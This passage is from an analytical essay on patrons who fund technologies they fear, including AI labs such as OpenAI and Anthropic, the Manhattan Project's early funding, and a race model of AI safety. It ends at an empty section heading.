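# When safety-motivated patrons fund the capabilities they fear: lessons from the history of science philanthropy

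## Patrons, their instruments and the cases compared

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic, a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company closed the day with a market value of about $1.76 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Moskovitz was uneasy. He told The New York Times that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety, not racing", in a statement reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

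Moskovitz is a safety-motivated patron, meaning someone who funds research by gift, grant or investment, partly to reduce a danger from the technology being funded. The practice is older than AI. In 1939, physicists who feared an atomic bomb asked the American government for money to find out whether a chain reaction was possible, and health agencies have since paid virologists to study how a dangerous influenza virus might become transmissible. Such funding advances a capability (what the technology makes it possible to do, including harmful uses) and may give the patron some influence over how people develop and use it. Whether that influence is worth the added capability depends a good deal on what the patron can still do after paying.

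### What a patron can do after paying

In American common law, a donor who has completed a gift to a charity cannot sue to enforce its terms unless the donor expressly reserved the right to do so. The state's attorney general enforces them on the public's behalf. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter in a legal casebook, reprints a Connecticut decision that applies this rule. John W. Sterling, who died in 1918, left Yale money for a memorial building, and in 1996 the university approved a plan to demolish large parts of the divinity quadrangle built with that money. An heir, some alumni donors and some students sued. The court ruled that none of them could sue, and agreed with the trial judge that Sterling himself, if he were still alive, could not have enforced the conditions of his gift.

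A grant is a gift that a foundation or agency makes through a formal process, often in instalments, and the recipient usually has to file reports. Foundations classify grants by how much freedom the recipient has. The Mott Foundation's *Types of Support* defines a general purpose (unrestricted) grant as one that supports the full range of the recipient's activities and lets the recipient decide how to spend it, while project support (a restricted grant) pays for specific activities or programmes.

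Restricting a gift gives the patron control on paper, but the patron may be unable to enforce the restriction in court. In 2001 Edwin and Karl Hardt, the executors of an estate, gave $4.2 million to the Vitae Foundation, an anti-abortion charity, for advertising campaigns in ten named markets. Vitae's president signed a letter agreeing to the terms. The Hardts alleged that nearly half of the money Vitae then spent went to administration, and that some went to markets outside the agreement. The Missouri courts dismissed their suit because the Hardts had no standing to bring it, and did not decide whether Vitae had broken the agreement. Goodwin's *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts* describes such diversion as frequent, and adds that attorneys general find it virtually impossible to monitor how each charity handles its restricted gifts.

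A donor can write the gift so that the money returns, or passes to someone else, if the recipient fails to do a specified thing. The donor then keeps an interest in the property, so a court will hear the case. *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century* (McLaughlin, 2025) finds a trend towards letting donors sue, but the trend is so haphazard that different rules may govern the same gift for arbitrary reasons.

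Patrons can also use instalments to influence a recipient without going to court. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker funded largely by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory. The money was general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it liked. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one before any renewal. Its limited influence over OpenAI's spending came from the money it had not yet promised.

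Equity is ownership in a company, which the patron acquires by buying shares. Shares normally carry a claim on the company's value, sometimes a vote, and a right to sell that may be restricted. The vote can give the patron little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, with no general vote. A single founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. An investor's percentage stake can also shrink through dilution, when the company issues new stock. If a company issues one new share for every four existing ones, an investor who owned 10% ends up with 8% without having sold anything.

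Selling shares is also complicated. Smith (2005), in *The Exit Structure of Venture Capital*, collected data from 367 venture-backed companies and concluded that the usual mix of contract terms locks investors in at first, and that they gain control over their exit later through further board seats and contractual rights. Even when a patron can sell, a sale to another investor takes no money from the company, which keeps what the patron originally paid. Selling old shares may therefore only remove the patron from the list of owners, whereas stopping a grant withdraws money from the work.

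With a large enough gift or investment, a patron may also obtain a board seat. Directors vote on the company's main decisions, and in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, they have almost unlimited access to the company's information. But as the corporate lawyers Gasaway and Winter (2025) explain in *The Board Observer*, directors also owe the corporation duties of care and loyalty. A patron's appointee therefore has to serve the company and generally has to keep its secrets. These duties conflict somewhat less with a patron's safety aims in a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* it says this form gives its board "legal latitude". That latitude lets a director argue for slower work at some cost to profit, but the director still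 has only one vote.

Moskovitz was a board observer at Anthropic, a position that let him attend board meetings but not vote. Observers are common in private companies. Gasaway and Winter cite a January 2024 survey in which 82% of venture capital funds reported using them. An observer owes the company no fiduciary duty and has no automatic right to information. The observer's rights depend on the contract, which typically grants access to meetings and papers, with exceptions, especially for legal advice and trade secrets. *Board Observers*, an article in a law review symposium, describes the role as "control without formal control". That seems to overstate the influence of a patron whose views the board does not share, since the directors can listen to an observer's questions and still vote as they had intended.

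An observer seat also makes it harder for a patron to sell its stake. If the observer learns important facts that are not public, neither the observer nor the investor who made the appointment can trade on them. Gasaway and Winter advise that an investor who wants to be free to trade have its observer stop attending meetings or give up the seat. A patron may therefore be less free to sell because its observer has learned that a danger is getting worse.

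A trust separates holding property from benefiting from it. Whoever creates the trust hands property to trustees, who must use it as the trust's terms direct. In a charitable trust, that use must serve a stated charitable purpose. The attorney general can enforce that purpose, and in some states, including Missouri, the trust's creator can also sue to enforce it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more unusual case, since its trustees hold voting power but almost no wealth. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside counsel who helped the company design the trust, describes it as having a purpose but no particular beneficiaries. Its special shares would in time elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. In that 2023 design, groups of stockholders who had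 held enough stock for long enough could enforce the trust, and a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the later filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. An investor who buys into Anthropic because of the trust therefore relies on trustees the investor does not appoint, and on other people choosing not to amend the trust or overrule its trustees.

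### Levers, replacement and acceleration

These instruments rely on three levers. *Funding terms* are written conditions on money, covering its purpose, instalments, reporting, forbidden work and the return of funds. *Governance rights* are powers over an organisation's decisions, such as a board seat, a veto or the right to elect directors. *Exit* means ending support by stopping payments, resigning a seat, or selling or giving away shares.

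A patron can set terms most easily before the first payment, while the recipient still wants something from the patron. Governance rights last longer, but the patron shares that power with others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that just before Anthropic's public offering, holders of voting preferred stock (the kind venture investors usually buy) elected one of seven directors, common stockholders elected two, and the trust had four seats to fill. A patron can repeatedly threaten to leave, but can leave only once and then has no seat from which to object.

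Even when a patron holds a lever, judging whether the money helped requires two further quantities, replacement and acceleration. *Replacement* is other money that takes the place of the patron's if the patron declines or leaves. If other donors would have supplied nine-tenths of a $30 million grant, the patron has added $3 million to the work. *Acceleration* is how much earlier a dangerous capability arrives because of the patron's money. Nobody can observe when the capability would have arrived without that money, so any figure for acceleration is an estimate, and much the same is true of replacement.

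If other funders would immediately replace all of a patron's money, the grant does not speed up the work, and the patron can say with some justification that the recipient would have had the money anyway. But a recipient who can easily get money elsewhere has little reason to accept hard terms or fear the patron's departure, which is a reason to doubt the patron's influence.

Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue, and justified its grant by the partnership, which included a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled the attitude of OpenAI's Sam Altman as "hey would you like to join in on this?", with no hard feelings if the answer was no. If that recollection is right, the grant probably did little to speed up OpenAI's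 work, and the seat depended on goodwill, which can get a patron onto a board but is unreliable in a dispute.

### The cases

Patrons can bargain only over dangers they already have in mind, so it helps to sort the cases by when each patron's fear arose.

In most of the cases, the fear came before the payment. The physicist Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb when he pressed the American government to fund chain-reaction research, most of which the government paid for. The US National Institutes of Health feared an influenza pandemic before it funded work on transmissible strains. Open Philanthropy wrote about accidents and deliberate misuse in the document announcing its grant to OpenAI, and Anthropic's first backers were investing in a company whose founders had left OpenAI largely over safety. Fear also came before Elon Musk's gifts to OpenAI, the early investments in DeepMind (a London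 AI laboratory that Google later bought) and the funding of gene drives, which are engineered genetic changes that pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring and so can spread through a wild population.

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for physics in the hope of advancing knowledge and medicine. At the time, anyone could see that science might serve war, but few could have said how physics would. The Foundation had only this general fear, so it did not attach conditions aimed at a specific danger. It was not strictly a safety-motivated patron, and it serves here as a comparison. It developed a more specific worry later, and after the war it moved away from experimental physics, in part because it had learned that it could not control the applications, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research*.

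Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Scientists published a warning about these bacteria in 2024, before anyone had made any, so funders could still refuse to support the work.

| Case | Patron | Fear | Instrument | Lever held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-reaction research, from 1939 | US government, at Szilard's urging | German atomic bomb | Research funding | Government: control of the project; Szilard: none | US bombs fell on Japan after Germany's defeat |
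| Berkeley cyclotron | Rockefeller Foundation | General only | Grant | None over later uses | Helped to show how to separate uranium for a bomb |
| Transmissible influenza | US National Institutes of Health | Natural pandemic | Restricted funding | Funding terms | Pause on new funding, 2014–17, then special review |
| Gene drives | Gates Foundation and other sponsors | Uncontrolled spread in the wild | Restricted grants | Funding terms | Sponsors published shared principles in 2017 |
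| Mirror bacteria | Public and private science funders | Infections that immune systems miss | Grant, if any | Refusal | Scientists urged funders not to pay |
| DeepMind | Jaan Tallinn, Musk and other investors | Careless development of powerful AI | Equity | Influence as early shareholders | Google bought the company in 2014 |
| OpenAI, founding gifts | Musk | Powerful AI in one company's hands | Gifts | Board seat until 2018 | Jury rejected his lawsuit in 2026 |
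| OpenAI, 2017 grant | Open Philanthropy | Accidents and misuse | Unrestricted grant | Board seat, renewal | Effect of the seat in dispute |
| Anthropic | Moskovitz, Tallinn and others | Unsafe AI, racing | Equity | Observer seat (Moskovitz), exit | Public company; Moskovitz's stake now in a non-profit |

OpenAI has two rows because its patrons held different instruments and fared differently. Musk sued over the company's turn from its non-profit origins and lost before a jury in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a restructuring under which the non-profit survives as a foundation with 26% of the business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. A donor without standing to sue has to rely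 on those officials.

The cases include government agencies as well as private philanthropists because the state has provided most of the patronage since 1945. Military, industrial and government money grew so much after that year that, in the Rockefeller Archive Center's account, the Rockefeller Foundation could withdraw from its leading role in basic research. Agencies also use the same instruments as foundations, such as setting conditions, paying in instalments and stopping payment. The influenza case offers a fuller record of such conditions at work than any private grant in the table. The comparison is limited because governments, unlike foundations, can classify research, regulate it or take it over, as the American government did with the bomb.

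The table has only nine cases, included because they are well known, and this probably skews it toward bad outcomes. Journalists and historians write about cases in which the capability arrived and somebody regretted it. A patron who funded a feared technology that came to nothing has probably left no famous story, and a patron who quietly declined to fund one has left even less. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the share of bad outcomes in the last column as a failure rate.

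The four AI rows are also not independent of one another. Musk backed both DeepMind and OpenAI, and Tallinn backed both DeepMind and Anthropic. Moskovitz funded Open Philanthropy's grant and also held his own stake in Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy made that grant, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later Anthropic's chief executive, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. One circle of people with similar beliefs about AI made most of these decisions, so the four rows provide less evidence than four independent cases would. The cases can show, step by step, how a restriction fails or a board seat loses its influence, but not how often either happens.

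## Why patrons pay for what they fear

A patron who fears a technology can usually decline to fund it, so a patron who does fund it needs a reason. Patrons have offered five arguments for doing so and tend to conflate them, but each depends on its own factual premise, which can be false even when the rest of the reasoning is sound.

### Five arguments for paying

Some patrons fund careful people to work faster on a capability the patrons fear, so that a dangerous actor doesn't get it first. They reason that such an actor is already working on it, or soon will be, and that careful people who have it first can deter that actor or reduce its advantage. This reasoning depends on the dangerous actor being close to the goal, because if nobody else is close, the patron has paid to create the danger.

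Some patrons fund research on a threat in order to build a defence against it. They reason that nobody can prepare for a danger without knowing how it works, and that finding out may mean making a contained version of it, as with the influenza research funded by American health agencies. They assume that the knowledge helps defenders more than attackers, but whether it does varies a great deal between technologies.

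Some patrons fund a laboratory to gain influence over it, on the theory that people who run laboratories listen to those who pay for them. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI rested mainly on this argument. The argument holds only if the recipient at some point makes a sacrifice at the patron's request that it would not otherwise have made. Years of friendly meetings are poor evidence that this will happen.

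A careful patron may fund work it fears *to displace careless money*. If a laboratory wants $10 million and will take it from whoever offers first, a careful patron who pays keeps a careless one out. This works only if the laboratory stops raising money at $10 million. A company that can issue more shares may take $10 million from each patron, in which case the careful patron's money doubles the company's budget.

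Some early investors in DeepMind put money in mainly to keep watch on what the company was doing. This information is worth paying for if the patron will be free to act on it, but an investor bound to secrecy may learn of a danger and be unable to warn anyone.

It is hard to argue both that the work was coming anyway and that one's money let a particular team finish first. To claim both, a patron has to believe that the money speeds up that team without speeding up the field. The best-documented attempt to fund research this way began with a borrowed cheque.

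### Szilard's money

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, spent much of the 1930s looking for a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one splitting atom go on to split others. He saw early what Germany was becoming. In *Reminiscences*, he describes taking an empty train from Berlin to Vienna in 1933. The next day, the same train was overcrowded, and the Nazis stopped it at the frontier and interrogated everyone aboard.

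Szilard's first prospect of large private money came before anyone had discovered fission. Lewis Strauss was an investment banker who, according to the Nuclear Museum, had set up a fund for radium treatment after his mother died of cancer. An *Aide Memoire* of 8 March 1938 records that Strauss, on behalf of friends, was interested in giving $100,000 to $200,000 for an experimental high-voltage plant based on the patents of Szilard and two colleagues. The purposes it lists include medicine, power and "the national defence". A company would own the patents, the inventors would hold nearly as many shares of one class as the first investors, and Szilard would sit on the board. The memorandum was not binding, but Strauss did agree to pay lawyers $300 to $400 to amend one of Szilard's patent applications. The bill came to far more.

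Then, in January 1939, Szilard learned that German chemists had split uranium. In his account, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, his immediate aims were to find out whether splitting uranium releases neutrons and to keep the answer from the Germans. He wrote to Strauss about the discovery and approached wealthy friends, who asked how sure he was that the experiment would work. A less wealthy friend, the inventor Benjamin Liebowitz, wrote him a cheque. On 3 March, at Columbia University, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon, using rented radium and a block of beryllium sent from Oxford.

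The size of Liebowitz's loan is uncertain. Szilard remembered $2,000, while the Nuclear Museum's profile of Liebowitz gives $5,000, which may include later loans. Notes filed with Szilard's drafts, under the title *America 1938 through November 1940*, date the cheque to 9 March, six days after the experiment. In February Szilard had arranged to rent the radium with money he collected from several friends, so Liebowitz's cheque probably covered spending already under way. Szilard ran the money through a tax-free body he called the Association for Scientific Collaboration, which was soon renting 2.35 grams of radium, had 500 pounds of uranium oxide, and was paying a chemist and part of Zinn's living expenses. The money was borrowed, and Szilard hoped to find a larger funder who would let him repay it.

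Szilard had less success with secrecy. On 2 February he had written to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing that physicists in France, Britain and America keep any such results among themselves. His colleague Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and thought it sensible to play down the possibility. Both Columbia groups sent papers to a journal and asked it to delay publication. After Joliot published in March, Columbia's head of physics, George Pegram, decided to publish too. About a month after Joliot's note, the German physicist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to their War Office about the new physics. Szilard's patents had not helped him persuade his colleagues. Physics Today (1976) describes colleagues who suspected he was after money and found scientific secrecy alien.

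The US Navy listened to Fermi in the spring of 1939 but told Szilard in July that it had almost no way to support such research. So Szilard drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August, and Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, took it to President Roosevelt in October. That same month Szilard asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite. Its research director replied that lending it would be gambling with the stockholders' money, and the company offered only to sell him the graphite.

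Szilard wanted the government's blessing rather than its money, so that he could raise funds from foundations. In 1939 and 1940 foundations still paid for most American work on chain reactions and isotope separation, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But at the first meeting of Roosevelt's Uranium Committee, on 21 October, an army colonel asked Szilard how much he needed. He said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with further experiments. The colonel explained at length that wars are won by morale, not weapons. The physicist Eugene Wigner replied that perhaps the army's budget should be cut, then, and the colonel gave way.

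The promised $6,000 would buy a few tons of graphite. Five days after the meeting, Szilard (1939) estimated in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* that a full test might take 100 tonnes of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide, which was more than a friend could fund personally.

Months passed without word from Washington. In February 1940 Szilard sent a journal a paper describing how a graphite and uranium system could sustain a chain reaction, and asked the editor to hold it. Einstein then wrote to Sachs that the paper would appear unless someone stopped it, and Sachs passed the letter to the president. Szilard had spent a year urging secrecy, but was now using the threat of publication to get funded. The committee met again in April, and the $6,000 arrived that spring.

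After that, Szilard had little to bargain with. In June the committee's chairman dissolved a technical group that included Szilard and Fermi, because Congress might object if the government spent half a million dollars on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. Vannevar Bush, who took charge of the programme that summer, barred foreign-born scientists from committee membership and blocked further publication on uranium, as Atomic Archive recounts. Szilard had asked for this secrecy, but it meant he could no longer threaten to publish. In November Columbia received a $40,000 federal contract to develop the system he and Fermi had designed, and put him on the payroll at $4,000 a year, whereas the 1938 plan would have given him shares and a board seat.

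From February 1942 Leo Szilard was chief physicist at the Chicago laboratory where Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction that December. In the spring of 1945 he took his worries about the bomb to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was unmoved. In July he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition went through army channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

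### What Germany was doing

Szilard's fear was reasonable when he began. In April 1940 the committee learned that the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute had a large uranium programme, and according to the Nuclear Museum, the news gave the committee's work momentum. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that uranium would not yield a weapon in time for the war, and it gave up control of the research. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The last German experimental reactor, in a cellar at Haigerloch, never sustained a chain reaction.

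So Germany had dropped out of the race more than three years before the first American test, and the Americans had good evidence of this eight months before the test. The $2,000 was still not a mistake. When Fermi called 10% a remote possibility, the physicist Isidor Rabi answered that it was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and he was right. But an argument based on a rival's progress justifies spending only while the rival may be making progress, and nobody had made the later, much larger payments conditional on that. By the time the argument no longer held, the people who had made it had no way to stop the work.

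Secrecy may have hurt the German bomb effort more than American speed did. In 1940 Columbia withheld Fermi's measurement of how few neutrons graphite absorbs. In Germany, Walther Bothe's measurement of graphite's absorption was too high, and the German teams came to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered. If it mattered a lot, Szilard did more to hinder a German bomb by keeping Fermi's result unpublished than by raising money.

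### The argument for being at the frontier

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model to behave, the company admits that it is building a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have developers focused on safety at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

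Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds a version of the defence argument. It argues that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how both change with scale. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the company expects that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic also concedes that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and calls this a difficult trade-off.

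Put together, the bet needs four things to be true:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not this developer does.
2. This developer is more careful than they are, and will stay so under commercial pressure.
3. Being at the frontier lets it turn that care into something useful, such as safety methods that rivals adopt.
4. Its presence does not make the race so much faster or rougher that the gain disappears.

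Most public debate is about the first premise, but an investor probably has more reason to worry about the fourth, because even a developer that is sincere, careful and good at research could make the race worse by joining it.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

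Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. It also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the risk balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. Teams take more care when *µ* is high, meaning that luck and skill matter more than cutting corners.

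The model's more surprising result concerns information. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When everyone can see everyone's position, a leader with a close rival has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were near the left-hand column, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now publish benchmark scores with each new model, which puts them much nearer the right-hand column. More teams make the risk worse, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes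 a weak winner less likely. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Every team in the model has the same preferences, so it does not directly describe a newcomer that cares more about safety than its rivals do, but it can be extended to include one. Suppose a third team that always takes full precautions joins the two teams in the top left of the table, which both choose full safety. Either of the original teams now gains *ε*/2 by cutting safety slightly and loses only *ε*/3, so both cut. They settle at a safety level of about 0.77, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to roughly 18%. If the third team had the same preferences as the others, the chance would be 33%.

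Even a perfectly careful new company makes things worse if it adds a competitor, but it makes things better if it replaces a careless one that would otherwise have entered. The claim that "powerful AI is coming regardless" does not settle which of these a new company would do, because the other teams could carry on even if no other team would have taken its place.

The model doesn't include money, but a patron's money would presumably raise one team's capability, and the effect would depend on which team received it. When capabilities are public, funding the leader widens its lead and lets it be more careful, while funding the runner-up narrows the gap and pushes the leader to take less care. A patron who backs a promising newcomer for being careful may therefore make the leader less careful.

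These results depend on strong simplifications. The model assumes that the race happens once, that only the winner's system matters, that safety never helps a product work, and that no regulator exists. Commenters in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, raised the last two. The model also assumes that one team's safety research can't make another team safer, which leaves out the third premise of Anthropic's bet. If rivals adopt a newcomer's safety methods, that could outweigh the effect of one more competitor, but the model doesn't estimate how likely that is.

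### When every developer makes the same argument

Any developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals, and several have. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with people who distrusted an existing developer, and each group may have been right. But each new company added another frontier developer and gave the others a further reason to hurry. The claim that others will go ahead regardless also becomes truer as more people act on it. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises Amodei for saying flatly that others will go ahead, while ruling out most of what might be done about it.

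A defender of Anthropic can reply that an argument can be sound even if careless people also use it. If one developer really is more careful, its withdrawal leaves the field to less careful developers, even if they falsely claim to be careful too. This seems correct, but it gives an outsider no way to tell which developer is more careful.

A better reply is that a company at the frontier can press for rules that bind all companies, and that governments will take it more seriously than they would a critic with no models of its own. Such rules would change the race. A patron can also check to some extent whether the company is pressing for them, since its lobbying is partly visible. By Anthropic's own account, the record so far is modest. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the measures it and other safety advocates had mostly pursued, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were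 "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible.

A patron can also look for restraint that required some sacrifice from the developer. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy the model, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

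## How much a patron's money changes

A patron deciding whether to fund an AI developer can roughly estimate how much harm its money might do and how much influence would make up for that harm. Nobody can measure most of the inputs, but writing them down shows which guesses matter.

### Estimating the acceleration

Suppose the patron declines. With probability *p*, other funders replace the money and the developer's work is delayed by *d* months. Otherwise the venture fails, and someone else does the same work *L* months later than the developer would have. The expected delay is *pd* + (1 − *p*)*L* months.

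Rivals carry on in the meantime, so the field as a whole usually loses less time than the venture does. If *w* is the share of the venture's delay that passes to the whole field, the patron's money brings the capability forward by

*A* = *w*[*pd* + (1 − *p*)*L*].

As an illustration, with made-up inputs, let *p* be 0.9, *d* 2 months, *L* 9 months and *w* 0.2. Then *A* = 0.2 × (1.8 + 0.9) = 0.54 months, or about 16 days. Changing one input at a time gives:

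| Input changed | Acceleration in months |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| *p* = 1 (replacement certain) | 0.40 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 1.10 |
| *d* = 0 (replacement immediate) | 0.18 |
| *d* = 6 months | 1.26 |
| *L* = 24 months | 0.84 |
| *w* = 0.05 | 0.14 |
| *w* = 1 | 2.70 |

Debates about such investments are mostly about *p*, but *w* can matter more. A laboratory well behind the leaders can lose three months without anyone else slowing down, whereas a delay at the leading laboratory may relieve the pressure on all the others. *w* also changes over time. Someone who funds a small laboratory with a low *w* may find five years later that it leads the field, and by then the early money has already had its effect.

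The delay *d* is the delay to the work, which may be shorter than the delay in funding because a company with a year's cash can keep its researchers busy while it looks for another investor. Any delay beyond *L* makes no difference, because someone else will have done the work by then. If *d* equals *L*, then *p* drops out and the acceleration is *wL*.

The formula measures only time, so it leaves out the effect of adding a competitor. In the extension of Armstrong and colleagues' race model described earlier, adding a perfectly careful third team raised the chance of disaster from zero to about 18%. If a patron's *p* is 0.9, there is a one-in-ten chance that the third team exists because of the patron, which adds 1.8 percentage points of expected risk even if the money doesn't speed anything up.

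### How much influence would make up for it

The benefit to weigh against this is any change in the developer's conduct that would not have happened under the replacement. If the developer was going to test its models carefully anyway, the patron cannot count the testing as a benefit. The same goes for anything an ordinary investor would have demanded, such as competent accounts.

Let *h* be the rise in the chance of catastrophe for each month of acceleration, *r* the fall in that chance if the patron changes the developer's conduct, and *q* the probability that the patron does so. The investment helps if *q* is greater than *hA*/*r*. Suppose, again only for illustration, that *h* is 0.1 percentage points and *r* is 0.5. In the original example, the patron needs an 11% chance of changing the developer's conduct. If *p* is only 0.5, the patron needs 22%, and if *w* is 1, 54%. If *r* is only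 a tenth as large, the patron in the original example would need a probability above 100%, so no amount of influence of that kind would justify the money.

If nobody would have replaced a patron, that patron is also responsible for the developer's existence, for better or worse. Someone who accepts Anthropic's case for being at the frontier should count that as a benefit and hope that *p* is low, though most people who defend these investments claim that *p* is high.

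### The dispute over Anthropic's first round

In 2025 a critic from within the AI safety movement published a critique of Anthropic's founders. At OpenAI they had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT, and had published research showing that such models improve predictably with more data and computing power. They then started Anthropic as a competitor. Safety-minded billionaires invested in it, and respected figures in the movement encouraged engineers to apply. The critic concluded that people who thought they were making AI safer had sped up its development, by years in the case of OpenAI.

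Anthropic's backers are not to blame for most of that speed-up, since GPT-3 came out before the company existed. They funded another competitor, and the critic has weaker evidence about its early effect, including a 2023 pitch to investors for a model ten times as capable as the best then available and an early agent that could operate a web browser. The critic conceded that none of Anthropic's releases up to then was a major advance on the state of the art. This suggests that *w* was low in those years, though it probably wasn't in later ones.

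Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round, replied publicly that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He argued that if he had declined, venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better valuation. In the terms above, he was claiming a *p* near 1 and a small *d*. The critic agreed that the company could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere.

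Anj Midha, an early investor who tried to raise that money, remembers more difficulty. In 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), he recounts that 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic* reports that most of them asked what GPT-3 was, and that the founders lowered their target from $500 million to $100 million. Midha may be inclined to favor this story because he chose to invest, but Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) likewise reports that venture capitalists "weren't sold on Anthropic" in 2021, and that most still stayed away before the round that Spark Capital led in May 2023.

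*p* could still be high after 21 refusals, because a company does not need most investors to say yes. If each firm independently had a 1-in-22 chance of agreeing, approaching 50 more would give a 90% chance of at least one acceptance. But the firms' decisions were not independent, since the firms were all ignorant of language models, and one acceptance might not have raised enough money. The refusals matter more for *d*. If ordinary investors would not have invested until 2023, and nobody else would have done the same work sooner, then *d* and *L* are both about 24 months. With *w* still at 0.2, the acceleration is 4.8 months, about nine times the figure in the original example, and the patron would need a 96% chance of changing the company's conduct.

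The gap between that figure and the original example shows how much Tallinn's defence depends on the date. By the 2023 round, Clark described a "fervor" among venture capitalists for such companies in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The offering alone was more than 650 times the size of the round Tallinn led. For almost any single investor in that offering, *p* was close to 1 and *d* was close to zero.

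Tallinn also justified his investments by how he uses the profits. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so his giving grows with his wealth, and grows most if AI advances quickly, when it is most needed. This argument works even if he has no influence, because a venture capitalist with the same shares would have spent the profits on something else. But Tallinn acknowledged that he could not easily turn his holdings into cash, and that the policy works poorly if dangerous AI arrives before he can.

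He accepted one criticism as fair, that a single cheque may look better than the policy followed by everyone in a similar position. Three safety-minded backers may each say truthfully that the other two would cover a missing share, so that each has a *p* of 0.9. But the three together may have a *p* of only 0.5. The group's acceleration in the original example would then be 1.1 months, and none of the three would have counted the extra time. It is uncertain how closely one investor's refusal would be linked to another's, but some link is likely because most of these investments came from a small circle.

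### What Tallinn said before and after

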